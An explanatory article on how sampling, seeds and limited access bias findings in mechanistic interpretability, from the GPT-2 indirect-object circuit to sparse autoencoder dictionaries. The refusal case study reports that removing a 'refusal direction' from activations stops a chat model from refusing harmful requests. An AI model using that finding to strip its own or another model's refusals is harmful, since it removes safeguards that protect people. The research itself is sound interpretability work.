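# Sampling bias and incomplete access in mechanistic interpretability

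## Features, circuits and partial observation

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by identifying which properties of its input the network represents and which of its parts compute with them. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network but not the computation that results, so researchers have to recover that computation by experiment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern form of this work from visualisations of the filters in an image network, published in 2014, through a 2020 research programme that treated networks as features joined into circuits, and on to language models.

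Any one experiment uses only some of the possible inputs, examines only parts of the network, and depends on what the network's owner has released. Researchers usually draw broader conclusions, such as describing how a model does a task in general after running a few thousand sentences through it. Whether the evidence supports such a conclusion depends as much on sampling and access as on how neural networks work.

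### One sentence in one small model

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. GPT-2 small splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, or logit; a higher logit means a higher probability. The paper measures success by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 generated sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

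GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each token position separately). A component is any part of the network that a researcher treats as a unit, such as a head, an MLP block or a neuron, and its activation is the set of numbers it produces for a particular input. The model also keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, which starts as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position. The heads and MLP blocks in each layer take this vector as input and add their outputs to it, and a final matrix turns the result into logits. Only attention heads carry information from one position to another, so some head must bring "Mary" to the end of the sentence. Because the components' outputs are added together, a researcher can remove one output, or swap it for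 another, and rerun the rest of the computation.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as the fact that the name at this position has already occurred. The activations of *d* neurons form a point in a *d*-dimensional activation space, and researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in that space. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In the experiments of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), small networks did this when each feature was seldom active, with some interference between features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the condition as an ordering, with far fewer active features than neurons and far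 fewer neurons than features.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a second network, which a researcher trains on the activations of the first. In the notation of Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, it turns an activation x of *d* numbers into a longer list h, and rebuilds x from that list:

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

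x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W and b are weights that training adjusts to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term grows when the reconstruction x̂ is poor. The second grows with the total activity in h, so it pushes most entries of h to zero. The researcher scales this second term with λ.

Each entry of h is a latent, which is only a candidate for a feature. The dictionary of latents depends on the text used to train the autoencoder. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that autoencoders trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat-formatted text had one. The reconstruction is also incomplete, so an analysis of the latents misses whatever is in the remainder. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with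 the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million latents, the model's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Circuits, patching and ablation

A circuit is a subgraph of components and connections that, according to the researcher, produces a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary-and-John task. Its main path has three stages. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name is a repeat and record where it first appeared. At the end of the sentence, a second group uses this information to reduce a third group's attention to both occurrences of "John". The third group, the Name Mover Heads, then attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

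The evidence for such a story comes from intervention. In activation patching, the researcher replaces some activations with ones stored from a run on a different input and observes how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026) explains the basic experiment for beginners, using two prompts and three runs. In the running example, the first run processes the sentence about Mary and John. The second processes the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and no answer stands out, and the researcher stores its activations. The third repeats the first, except that one head's activation comes from the second. If the logit difference drops, that head was carrying information that the change of names removed. Wang and colleagues used a narrower version, path patching, which replaces a head's output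 only along chosen routes to later components. They found three heads in the tenth and eleventh layers with especially large direct effects on the answer and called them Name Movers.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The researcher can set the activation to zero, to its average over some set of inputs, or to its value on another input. This choice affects the results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on an activation's usual level as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they used averages over the sentences with three unrelated names. An average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that some name is repeated, which is part of what the circuit has to work out. When they ablated all the attention heads outside their circuit in this way, but no other components, the circuit kept 87% of the full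 model's logit difference, a measure of its faithfulness.

### What a circuit claim estimates

Behind "this head moves the name" stands a number, and Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write it down. For one pair of inputs, the effect of a component is

S(e, x, x_corr) = Y(x, M_e(x_corr)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

Here e is the component (or an edge, the connection through which one component reads another's output), x is the clean input, and x_corr is the corrupted input, the one with the names changed. M_e(x) is the activation of e on x. Y is the output measure, such as the logit difference, when the model processes the input in the first slot with e held at the value in the second. So S is the patched run minus the clean run. If the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and 1.0 in the patched one, S is −2.5, and the head was helping.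 (Many researchers patch in the other direction, restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run, and there a helpful head scores positive.)

A claim about the task concerns many such pairs. Its target is the average

μ_e = E[S(e, x, x_corr)]

where E stands for the mean over all pairs (x, x_corr) in a population D. Nobody can list D. A researcher draws a finite set of pairs from it, averages their scores, and passes the averages for all components through a selection rule with its own settings, which keeps the high scorers and discards the rest. The circuit in the published diagram is the output of that whole procedure. It depends on the network, but also on the prompts, on the way of corrupting them and on the settings, and when Méloux and colleagues repeated the procedure on prompt sets redrawn with replacement from the original, the resulting circuits had on average little more than half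 of their combined edges in common.

Claims about features also generalise from a sample. A researcher who says that a latent stands for "repeated name" is describing all the text on which it activates, based only on the text that somebody examined. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally that an explanation is a parameter that researchers infer from finite traces of a computation, and that they should state its uncertainty and test it against rival hypotheses.

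An average may be the wrong quantity to estimate. A head that raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half has a μ_e of zero, so a selection rule based only on averages will drop it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) report in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that prompts with different wordings tend to activate different circuits, in which case the average over them may not describe what happens on any one prompt. The formula is still correct, but a claim about μ_e has to specify the population D, because μ_e is undefined without it.

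### Three kinds of partial observation

The most familiar way to see only part of a model is to run only some inputs through it. Wang and colleagues generated their hundred thousand sentences by inserting random names, places and objects into only 15 fixed templates, all of which name the giver twice and the recipient once.

A researcher may also leave out components or connections. Wang and colleagues, for example, did not intervene on the MLP blocks. In early tests, the model could still do the task after any single MLP block except the first was removed, which suggested that little was lost by leaving them out. But the model could not do the task when all the later MLP blocks were removed together. Removing heads can also mislead. When the team ablated all the Name Movers at once, they expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which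 they named Backup Name Movers, had taken over. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so there are 2^144 (about 10^43) sets of heads that one might remove, and every study of this sort tests only a selection of them.

The last restriction is limited access to the model and its training data. Access varies, and a user who can only send prompts and receive text cannot do patching, which requires reading M_e(x_corr) and writing it into another run. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many different accounts of a model's internals fit its inputs and outputs equally well. Missing training data is a less obvious problem. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 small but not the full set of web text it trained the model on, so an outsider cannot count how often sentences like the one about Mary and John occurred there, or in what wordings.

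### Bias, variance and non-identifiability

Partial observation leads to three different errors, which a hypothetical example can distinguish. Suppose the target population consists of sentences like the running example, half of which mention the recipient once and half twice (for instance, with "Mary had a good day" added in the middle). Suppose also that patching a certain head changes the logit difference by −3 on every sentence with one mention and by −1 on every sentence with two. The true average effect, μ_e, is then −2.

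A researcher who draws sentences at random from this population will not get exactly −2 because of sampling variance, which more data reduces. With 25 sentences, the standard error is 0.2, so most estimates fall between −2.4 and −1.6; with 2,500, it is 0.02.

A second researcher uses a template that mentions the recipient only once. She gets −3 from both 25 and 2,500 sentences. This is sampling bias: the sample differs systematically from the target population, and adding more sentences from the same template does not reduce the error of 1. Because her results do not vary, she cannot detect the error from them. To correct it, she needs to add sentences of the missing kind and weight the two kinds by their proportions in the target population. If the missing kind is rare, even a random sample may contain none of it. Alternatively, because bias depends on which population the sample is meant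 to represent, she can narrow her claim to sentences that mention the recipient once, for which −3 is correct.

The sentences missing from this example are plausible ones. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a circuit that works by spotting repeated names should fail when both names repeat, and they wrote such passages. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When they instead mentioned the giver an extra time, which made the passages equally long, the model preferred the wrong name in only 0.4% of cases. In the passages that repeated both names, the heads that steer attention away from "John" also attended to the second "Mary". The templates had never produced this pattern, and the published analysis does not cover it. Wang and colleagues found the failure because they understood the circuit, but 100,000 more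 sentences from the 15 templates would not have revealed it.

The third error is non-identifiability, which more data of the same kind cannot fix. Even if the average effect of the earlier head, μ_e = −2, is known exactly, one researcher could hold that the head passes on *which* name is the repeat, and another that it passes on *where* the repeat first stood. Patching the whole head replaces both pieces of information, so the two accounts predict the same effect on each sentence, whether −3 or −1. A different experiment might distinguish them. Wang and colleagues faced this question with the heads that steer attention away from "John", and answered it by building inputs that kept one signal intact and reversed the other. Both signals mattered, position more than identity.

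Many explanations of a network can pass the standard tests, even when every possible input is tested. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. There are only four possible inputs, so incomplete sampling can't explain the result. They searched every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly when run alone. Each circuit had, on average, 535.8 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They acknowledge that such small networks differ drastically from language models. When they trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, up to four gates, so the problem may be smaller in models that perform many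 tasks. But they say that anyone who expects it to disappear at scale should explain why.

In practice the three errors occur together, so it is hard to tell which one made a result unstable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard note that one would expect circuits to change from sample to sample under non-identifiability, but that too few prompts or a crude approximation of the scores can have the same effect. Collecting more data from the target population can both reduce the instability and help identify its cause, because only the disagreement due to sampling variance will shrink.

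### Why open weights are not a complete record

GPT-2 small's weights are public, so anyone can compute every activation it produces on a given sentence. But researchers can only sample its possible inputs, whereas they could test the exclusive-or network on all four of its inputs. The prompt about Mary and John is 14 tokens long, and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows more than 10⁶⁵ sequences of that length alone.

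Studying the weights directly avoids part of this problem. To check that the Name Movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name's position early in the model, multiplied it by the matrix that determines what the head writes, and looked at the logits that would result if the head attended only to that name. The name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is stronger evidence than observing the heads on 15 templates, because it does not depend on where the heads attend. But the test still relies on a sample of 1,000, and it shows only what a head would copy, not when it would attend to the right name.

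Counting only sensible sentences that pose the task does not help much either. Wu and colleagues observe that the possible templates for a task are effectively unlimited. They conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be out of reach, and that a researcher who alters a model through the circuit found on some templates cannot reliably predict the effect on other templates.

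## Choosing the text and learning features from it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns only from the activations a model produces on some chosen text, so choosing that text is the first sampling decision, made before any training. Most researchers choose web text. For example, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained the SAEs in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* on FineWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages. Web text is plentiful and resembles much of what language models learn from, but it contains few conversations between people and chat models.

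### Documents, token positions and authors

Each SAE training example is a single token position, and researchers seldom keep every position. Ghosh and colleagues dropped the marker that opens each text, along with every activation more than ten times the reference size. The first position in a text tends to have abnormally large activations. They ran Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on passages of 1,024 tokens. These choices are sensible, but the resulting dictionary cannot include features that appear only late in a long document.

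In chat data, a token's position may matter more than the wording. In one small chat model, the clearest refusal latents activate on the formatting tokens between the end of a harmful request and the start of the answer. Stripping out the formatting before collecting activations would remove the positions where those latents activate.

The answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of about a million conversations, come from many different models. A researcher who runs the collection through a single model therefore mostly records how that model processes other models' answers. For a claim about what a model does while it writes, the target population is the model's own output.

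Positions from the same document are not independent observations, because each activation depends on the tokens before it and neighbouring positions share a topic, a language and an author. A million tokens from a thousand documents therefore give less information about how text varies than a million tokens from a million documents.

### Rare features in a finite sample

Suppose that a feature is active on one token in 10 million, and that a researcher collects 10 million independent tokens. On average the sample contains one example, but the probability that it contains none is

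(1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37

If a feature occurs at random about once in every 10 million tokens, more than a third of 10-million-token samples will miss it entirely. With 30 million tokens, the probability of missing it falls to e⁻³, or about 5%. Even then, the researcher can expect only three examples, which is very few for learning a direction in a space of several hundred or several thousand dimensions.

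Clustering makes a rare feature much easier to miss. Suppose that documents are 1,000 tokens long and that the feature is active on 20 tokens in each document that contains it. If five documents in a million contain it, the overall rate is still one token in 10 million. But a sample of 10 million tokens has only 10,000 documents, of which on average 0.05 contain the feature, so the chance of missing it rises from 37% to 95%.

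Shuffling the tokens does not help, because it adds no new documents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, kept a store of 262,144 activations and drew 8,192 at random for each training step, which only stops a single document from filling a batch. Taking fewer tokens from each of many more documents does help, but the researcher must then run the model on more text and discard most of the activations.

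### Correcting the mixture

A feature can also be common in one kind of text and rare in another. Suppose a feature fires on 0.01% of web tokens and 2% of chat tokens, and that a researcher collects a sample that is 99% web text, while people use the model for chat 90% of the time.

| Kind of text | Share of sample | Share of use | Firing rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 99% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.10 |
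| Chat | 1% | 90% | 2% | 90 |

In the sample, the feature fires on 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 2%, or about 0.03% of tokens. In use, it fires on 0.10 × 0.01% + 0.90 × 2%, or about 1.8%. The rate in the sample is therefore 60 times too low. Adding more text in the same mixture would not reduce this sampling bias.

Reweighting corrects this. The researcher multiplies each token by the share of its kind in use divided by its share in the sample, which is the last column of the table, and the weighted average comes to 1.8%. But the estimate now depends almost entirely on the few chat tokens. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective size of a weighted sample as

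n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

For *n* tokens with these weights, Σw is *n* and Σw² is about 81*n*, so the effective size is *n*/81, or about 1.2% of the original. An estimate of the rate from ten million tokens is about as precise as one from 123,000 tokens drawn from actual use.

Stratified sampling avoids the loss. The researcher decides in advance how many tokens to draw from each kind of text, so that every kind she cares about is well represented. She then combines the rates for each kind in the proportions a given claim requires, so she can use one collection to support claims about several uses of the model.

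Neither method can recover a kind of text that the sample lacks. If the sample contains no code, there are no code observations to weight. Weights also can't correct for unrepresentative text within a kind. If the chat tokens all come from one public website, giving them a weight of 90 treats that website as representative of all chat.

One alternative is to select activations for variety. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. When they kept 5 million activations from a stream of 500 million, random selection left the average size of the activations unchanged, while selection for variety raised it by 29%. The SAEs trained on the varied activations reconstructed the model's ordinary activity less well, but their latents scored better on interpretability in 79% of the matched comparisons. A sample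 that misrepresents how the model usually behaves can therefore still produce an interpretable dictionary.

### How training turns a sample into a dictionary

To train an SAE, the researcher runs text through the frozen model under study, saves the activations at one layer, and draws a random batch of them. For each activation, the encoder (W_enc) computes h, the decoder (W_dec) computes x̂ from h, and the training program computes the loss introduced earlier, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss and moves on to the next batch. After each step, it usually rescales every decoder direction to length one. Dorrell (2026) points out in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking h and enlarging the decoder weights to match.

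The composition of the data enters through the average. If kind of text *k* makes up a share s_k of the training tokens, training minimises

L = Σ_k s_k · E_k[‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁]

where E_k is the mean over tokens of that kind. A simplified case shows what follows. Suppose that a feature adds strength *a* along its own direction whenever it is active, and that this direction is at right angles to all the others. With no latent for it, each active token costs a² in reconstruction error. With a latent of activation h, the cost is (a − h)² + λh, which is lowest when h = a − λ/2. The saving on each active token is then (a − λ/2)², so a latent for a feature that is active on a fraction *f* of the training tokens reduces the average loss by

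f · (a − λ/2)²

The SAE has a fixed number of latents, and training favours the features for which this quantity is largest. In the example above, moving from the web-heavy sample to the mixture in use raises *f* from 0.03% to 1.8%, which makes the quantity 60 times larger for the same feature even though the model is unchanged. In this calculation, the penalty also makes every latent activation too small by λ/2, and a feature weaker than λ/2 gets no latent however often it occurs.

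Newer designs remove the penalty. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* largest entries of h for each token, and BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the limit across a batch so that complicated tokens can use more latents than simple ones. Frequency still matters, because a latent that rarely helps has little effect on the average error.

A concept may be missing from the learned features for reasons unrelated to the text. ReLU passes back no training signal when its input is negative, so a latent that becomes inactive on every example may stay inactive, or "dead", permanently. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that dead latents result from the geometry of large, overlapping dictionaries and that poor data diversity alone cannot explain them. On artificial data made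 from 1,024 known, heavily overlapping directions, their TopK SAEs left more than 95% of latents dead at typical settings. They did not use the extra loss term that most researchers use to revive dead latents, so fewer should die in ordinary practice. Checking for dead latents is still worthwhile before concluding that a concept was absent from the sample.

### One text, different seeds

Before attributing a difference between two dictionaries to their training text, a researcher needs to know how much they would differ if they were trained on the same text. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which determines the initial weights.

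Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. They paired the encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared only if both pairings agreed and both cosines were at least 0.7. For SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia 160M, a small open model, 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B.

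Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. In one SAE, a latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written explanation of it predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one of them.

Sampling cannot explain this result, because both SAEs in each pair were trained on identical data. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the loss having many local optima, since training may settle in any of them. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. In a typical dictionary, 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures may look better because the dictionary was smaller and only the decoder directions had to match. The unstable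 latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and removing them harmed the reconstruction much less.

Yet together, the unstable latents occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each SAE uses different axes for a shared low-dimensional subspace. To test this, they built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a latent from the planar group reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce instability, though not that it produces all the instability in real models.

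It is a case of non-identifiability, because many sets of axes describe the same plane. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable only if separate training runs on infinite data would yield approximately the same directions and the same latent activations, apart from order and sign. More tokens of the same kind may not make an SAE identifiable by that standard. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training tokens from 10 million to 10 billion, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8%.

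Different text can help when two features always occur together in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no training objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate such features without further assumptions. But whether they always occur together depends on the sample. If every harmful request in a collection is also rude, a single latent for rude harmful requests reconstructs the activations well, and the researcher can separate the two features only by adding polite harmful requests or rude harmless ones.

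### Reconstruction settles before features do

Ghosh and colleagues tested how much data an SAE needs by keeping 5, 25 or 50 million activations from streams of 500 million and comparing the resulting SAEs with ones trained on the full amount. They used three language models and four SAE designs. Reconstruction came close to the full-data result with 5 million activations, and at 25 million the remaining gap was generally very small. Measures such as whether a single latent can identify a given concept were also near their full-data values.

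The latents took much longer to stabilize. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2.2% of latents matched one in the full-data SAE at 5 million activations, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. These matches used the same strict criterion as Paulo and Belrose. For a ReLU SAE, the share rose from 28% to 47% over the same range. A researcher who stopped collecting text when the reconstruction looked good would have a dictionary in which most latents were still changing.

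A weaker criterion, which requires only that the encoder and decoder pairings give a latent the same partner, hides the problem. At 5 million activations, 67% of the BatchTopK latents met it. In one ReLU SAE pair that also met it, the small-data latent responded to words about cancer and medical research, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

These shares should be compared with the 30% or 42% that Paulo and Belrose found between two SAEs that were both trained on all the data. Ghosh and colleagues may also have started their runs from the same initial weights, since two of the three example pairs they print have the same index in both dictionaries, which would otherwise be an unlikely coincidence. If so, dictionaries that differed in seed as well as budget would probably agree less.

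Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will converge to the same latents as one trained on all of it, under four conditions. Both runs must use the same objective, with the same weighting of the population; the average loss on the sample must approach the average over the population; training must find the best solution; and that solution must be unique up to the order of the latents. Collecting more text directly helps with only the second condition. The experiments on seeds give reason to doubt the last two.

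### One model, different text

Differences between seeds give a baseline for judging the effect of the text. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares SAEs trained on GPT-2 small. Between 55% and 83% of latents had a close match when the seed changed, depending on dictionary size, compared with 6% to 29% when the text changed. The 29% came from comparing the Pile with RedPajama, both broad collections, and the 6% from comparing RedPajama with TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The seed comparison used only two seeds, but the ranges do not overlap.

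The fullest test of what a dictionary can lose in this way concerns refusal, the earlier example. The researchers trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using text from the Pile and the other using LMSYS-Chat-1M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, with identical settings. Both datasets were put in the model's chat format, so formatting alone cannot explain the difference between the SAEs.

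Each SAE reconstructed its own kind of text better. On chat, the chat-trained SAE explained 81% of the variance in the activations and the web-trained one 75%; on web text, the figures were 74% and 81%. These gaps of six or seven points concealed a larger difference in how compactly the SAEs represented refusal. The researchers tested both SAEs on a direction that others had found without an SAE, by subtracting the average activation at the end of harmless requests from the average at the end of harmful ones. Removing this direction from the model's activations makes the model stop refusing. It took more than 32 latents from the web-trained SAE to reconstruct the direction better than a single latent from the chat-trained SAE did.

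The web-trained SAE had a latent related to harm, but it responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they appeared. In a test on 100 harmful instructions, removing this latent's direction was less effective at stopping refusals than removing the direction of the best latent from the chat-trained SAE. Removing the chat-trained latent's direction was also slightly more effective than removing the original refusal direction.

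The researchers trained only one SAE in each condition, on one small model, so the difference could have come from the random seed. That is unlikely, because SAEs with the ReLU design they used are among the more stable across seeds, and because the SAE trained on chat text again did better when they repeated the comparison with activations from the base model, before its chat training. It even did better than an SAE trained on web text with the chat model's activations. A more serious limit is that the method needs a known direction, so it can't test a concept that no other method has already located.

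Dorrell offers a check based on his proof that, in an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another one is. Suppose "dog" and "labrador" are latents with directions at right angles, and both have activation 1 on a text about labradors. Their total activity, which the sparsity penalty discourages, is 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with an activity of √2, about 1.41. Training will therefore replace "labrador" with a latent that covers both, and "dog" will be inactive on texts about labradors.

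Dorrell tested an SAE trained on GPT-2's activations from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Among some 14 million pairs of latents, he found no violations of the check's conditions on that text or on English Wikipedia, but he did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on code. A latent for French loan words, rare in English, was active across French text, including every time a latent for words like "as" fired. Another latent responded to islands and beaches in web text, but in code it was active only inside nested indentation. The check takes little compute and can indicate that a dictionary does not suit the text being studied. Its conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so passing does not show that the dictionary is complete.

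Training SAEs on text that the model wrote itself improves stability only in some comparisons. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) had each model generate its SAE's training text from only the marker that opens a document, on the theory that text outside a model's experience produces spurious latents. For Pythia 2.8B, two seeds shared 29% of latents with self-generated text, against 13% to 22% with collections of instructions that this model had not been trained to follow. For the smaller Pythia 1.4B, two of the three instruction sets did nearly as well as the self-generated text. In all five models tested, SAEs trained on web text from the Pile were more stable than those trained on self-generated text. Text that a model writes unprompted is also a poor sample of how it answers requests, so it is unclear whether this method would have found refusal.

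### Frequency and the contents of a dictionary

If features are similar in strength, the formula f · (a − λ/2)² implies that an SAE with N latents will represent roughly the N most frequent ones. The evidence mostly supports this. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million latents trained on it had latents for only about 60% of them. Across several groups of concepts, those that occurred more often in the data had latents in smaller SAEs. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, repeats an Anthropic suggestion that a feature active on one token in a billion would require a billion latents. This rule of thumb should hold if the frequency of the r-th most common feature is about 1/r.

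Such a correlation could have other causes, since a model may also represent common concepts more strongly. Deliberately changing a concept's frequency in the training text gives more convincing evidence. Researchers at Anthropic reported that an SAE learned more latents about biological weapons when they added extra synthetic text on that subject to its training mixture. The refusal experiment fits this pattern, since harmful instructions are much rarer in the Pile than in chat logs.

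How often a latent fires also affects whether SAEs trained with other seeds will find it. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents that fired most often tended to reappear with every seed, while the rarest tended to appear in a single SAE. *Position* (2025), which argues that the field should prioritize consistent features, also reports that consistency depends on frequency. It finds that TopK SAEs can reach an average matching score of about 0.80 on language-model activations, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries. This score is not comparable to the shared fraction of 30%, because the average can be high even when many rare latents are poorly matched.

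Training an SAE with a larger dictionary takes a lot of compute and may not reliably uncover more features. Some features may be curved surfaces in activation space, such as a circle for the days of the week. An SAE can keep lowering its loss by dividing such a surface more and more finely. In one simulation in which the most common feature had this form, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million distinct features.

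### What the SAE leaves out

Researchers usually report the size of the remainder, x − x̂, as explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations. The chat-trained SAE for Qwen left 19% of the variance unexplained even on chat text.

Explained variance is a poor guide to whether a dictionary is missing concepts because, like the training loss, it weights concepts by frequency. If a feature is active on 0.01% of tokens and its squared length when active equals the total variance of the activations, it accounts for about 0.01% of that variance. A dictionary that missed the feature entirely would score about 0.01 percentage points lower, far less than scores vary between SAEs.

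The remainder does not consist only of noise. Dorrell's analysis shows that an optimal dictionary can leave out a feature that varies widely while each of the latents is off, and a stronger penalty allows it to leave out more. A feature nested inside another stays in the remainder less easily. If the dictionary has a latent for "dog" and none for "labrador", training will tilt the "dog" direction towards labradors, so the latent will appear to mean something simpler than it does. When Dorrell applied SAEs trained on web text to code, the clearest signs of missing structure involved white space, which code uses differently from prose.

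Researchers who trace circuits through latents carry the remainder along as a separate error term, because discarding it would change the model's behaviour.

### Domain data, pooled seeds and tests without a data set

The simplest remedy is to train on text from the domain of interest, which worked for refusal but makes the SAE less general. The researchers had hoped to train an SAE once and reuse it for any task, but concluded that this now seemed much less likely. They suggest fine-tuning an existing SAE on the new domain, or training a very large one on diverse data. Mixing domains and oversampling the rare but important ones lets a single dictionary serve several purposes, but for a given number of latents, representing one kind of text better leaves less capacity for the others. Domain-specific training and oversampling both require knowing in advance which kind of text matters.

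To reduce instability, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs trained with different seeds, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE of the usual size from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, and its latents were more stable. A different SAE design can also reduce instability. On GPT-2, 0.3% of a ReLU SAE's latents were unstable, compared with 10% for a TopK SAE with about the same number of active latents, but the ReLU SAE explained 83% of the variance and the TopK SAE explained 89%.

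SAEs trained on the same text with different seeds can agree with each other and still share a sampling bias. If the text contains too few requests to refuse, they will all lack a latent for refusal. To find out whether a latent depends on the choice of text, a researcher has to compare dictionaries trained on different collections. In that comparison, only a minority of latents had even a close match.

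A few researchers want to avoid the data set. They propose pushing an activation slightly in a chosen direction and measuring how strongly the rest of the network responds. If training has made some directions special, the network should respond differently to them than to random ones. In preliminary work, one group summarised the response by an exponent that equals 2 when no direction is privileged. The exponent was about 2.3 for decoder directions from SAEs and other directions known to affect behaviour, while random directions and the main axes of variation in the data showed no such effect.

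The method still needs an input to supply a starting activation, but it depends much less on how often a concept occurs in a collection. It cannot yet be used to find features, because searching for directions with the highest possible exponent produces pathological ones. The researchers expect true features to score well above 2.3. The method would also miss any feature that is not a direction in activation space.

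### Whether a dictionary needs to be complete

A reasonable reply to much of this is that latents only need to be useful for the task at hand, even if another seed would have produced different ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a universal list of the features a model truly uses. The refusal latent was useful in this sense, which one could establish by removing it and counting refusals. Ghosh and colleagues similarly argue that an SAE that only has to reconstruct activations or support a classifier may need far less data than one whose individual latents are to serve as scientific evidence.

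The reply works for directly testable uses, although each test has its own target population. The web-trained SAE for Qwen was a useful decomposition on web text by the ordinary measures, but a bad one for studying refusal. The reply works less well for a more ambitious purpose that Paulo and Belrose mention, listing all of a model's features to verify a claim such as "a model will never lie". That requires inferring from the absence of a latent that the model lacks the corresponding feature. Any of the causes described above, from unrepresentative text to an unlucky seed, could leave a dictionary without a latent for lying even if the model represents lying.

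## Naming a feature from the examples that activate it

Training an SAE gives a researcher thousands of latents, each identified only by a number. To name one, she runs the model on a large body of text, collects the passages where the latent is most active, looks for something they share, and writes a label such as "song titles". Researchers name individual neurons in the same way.

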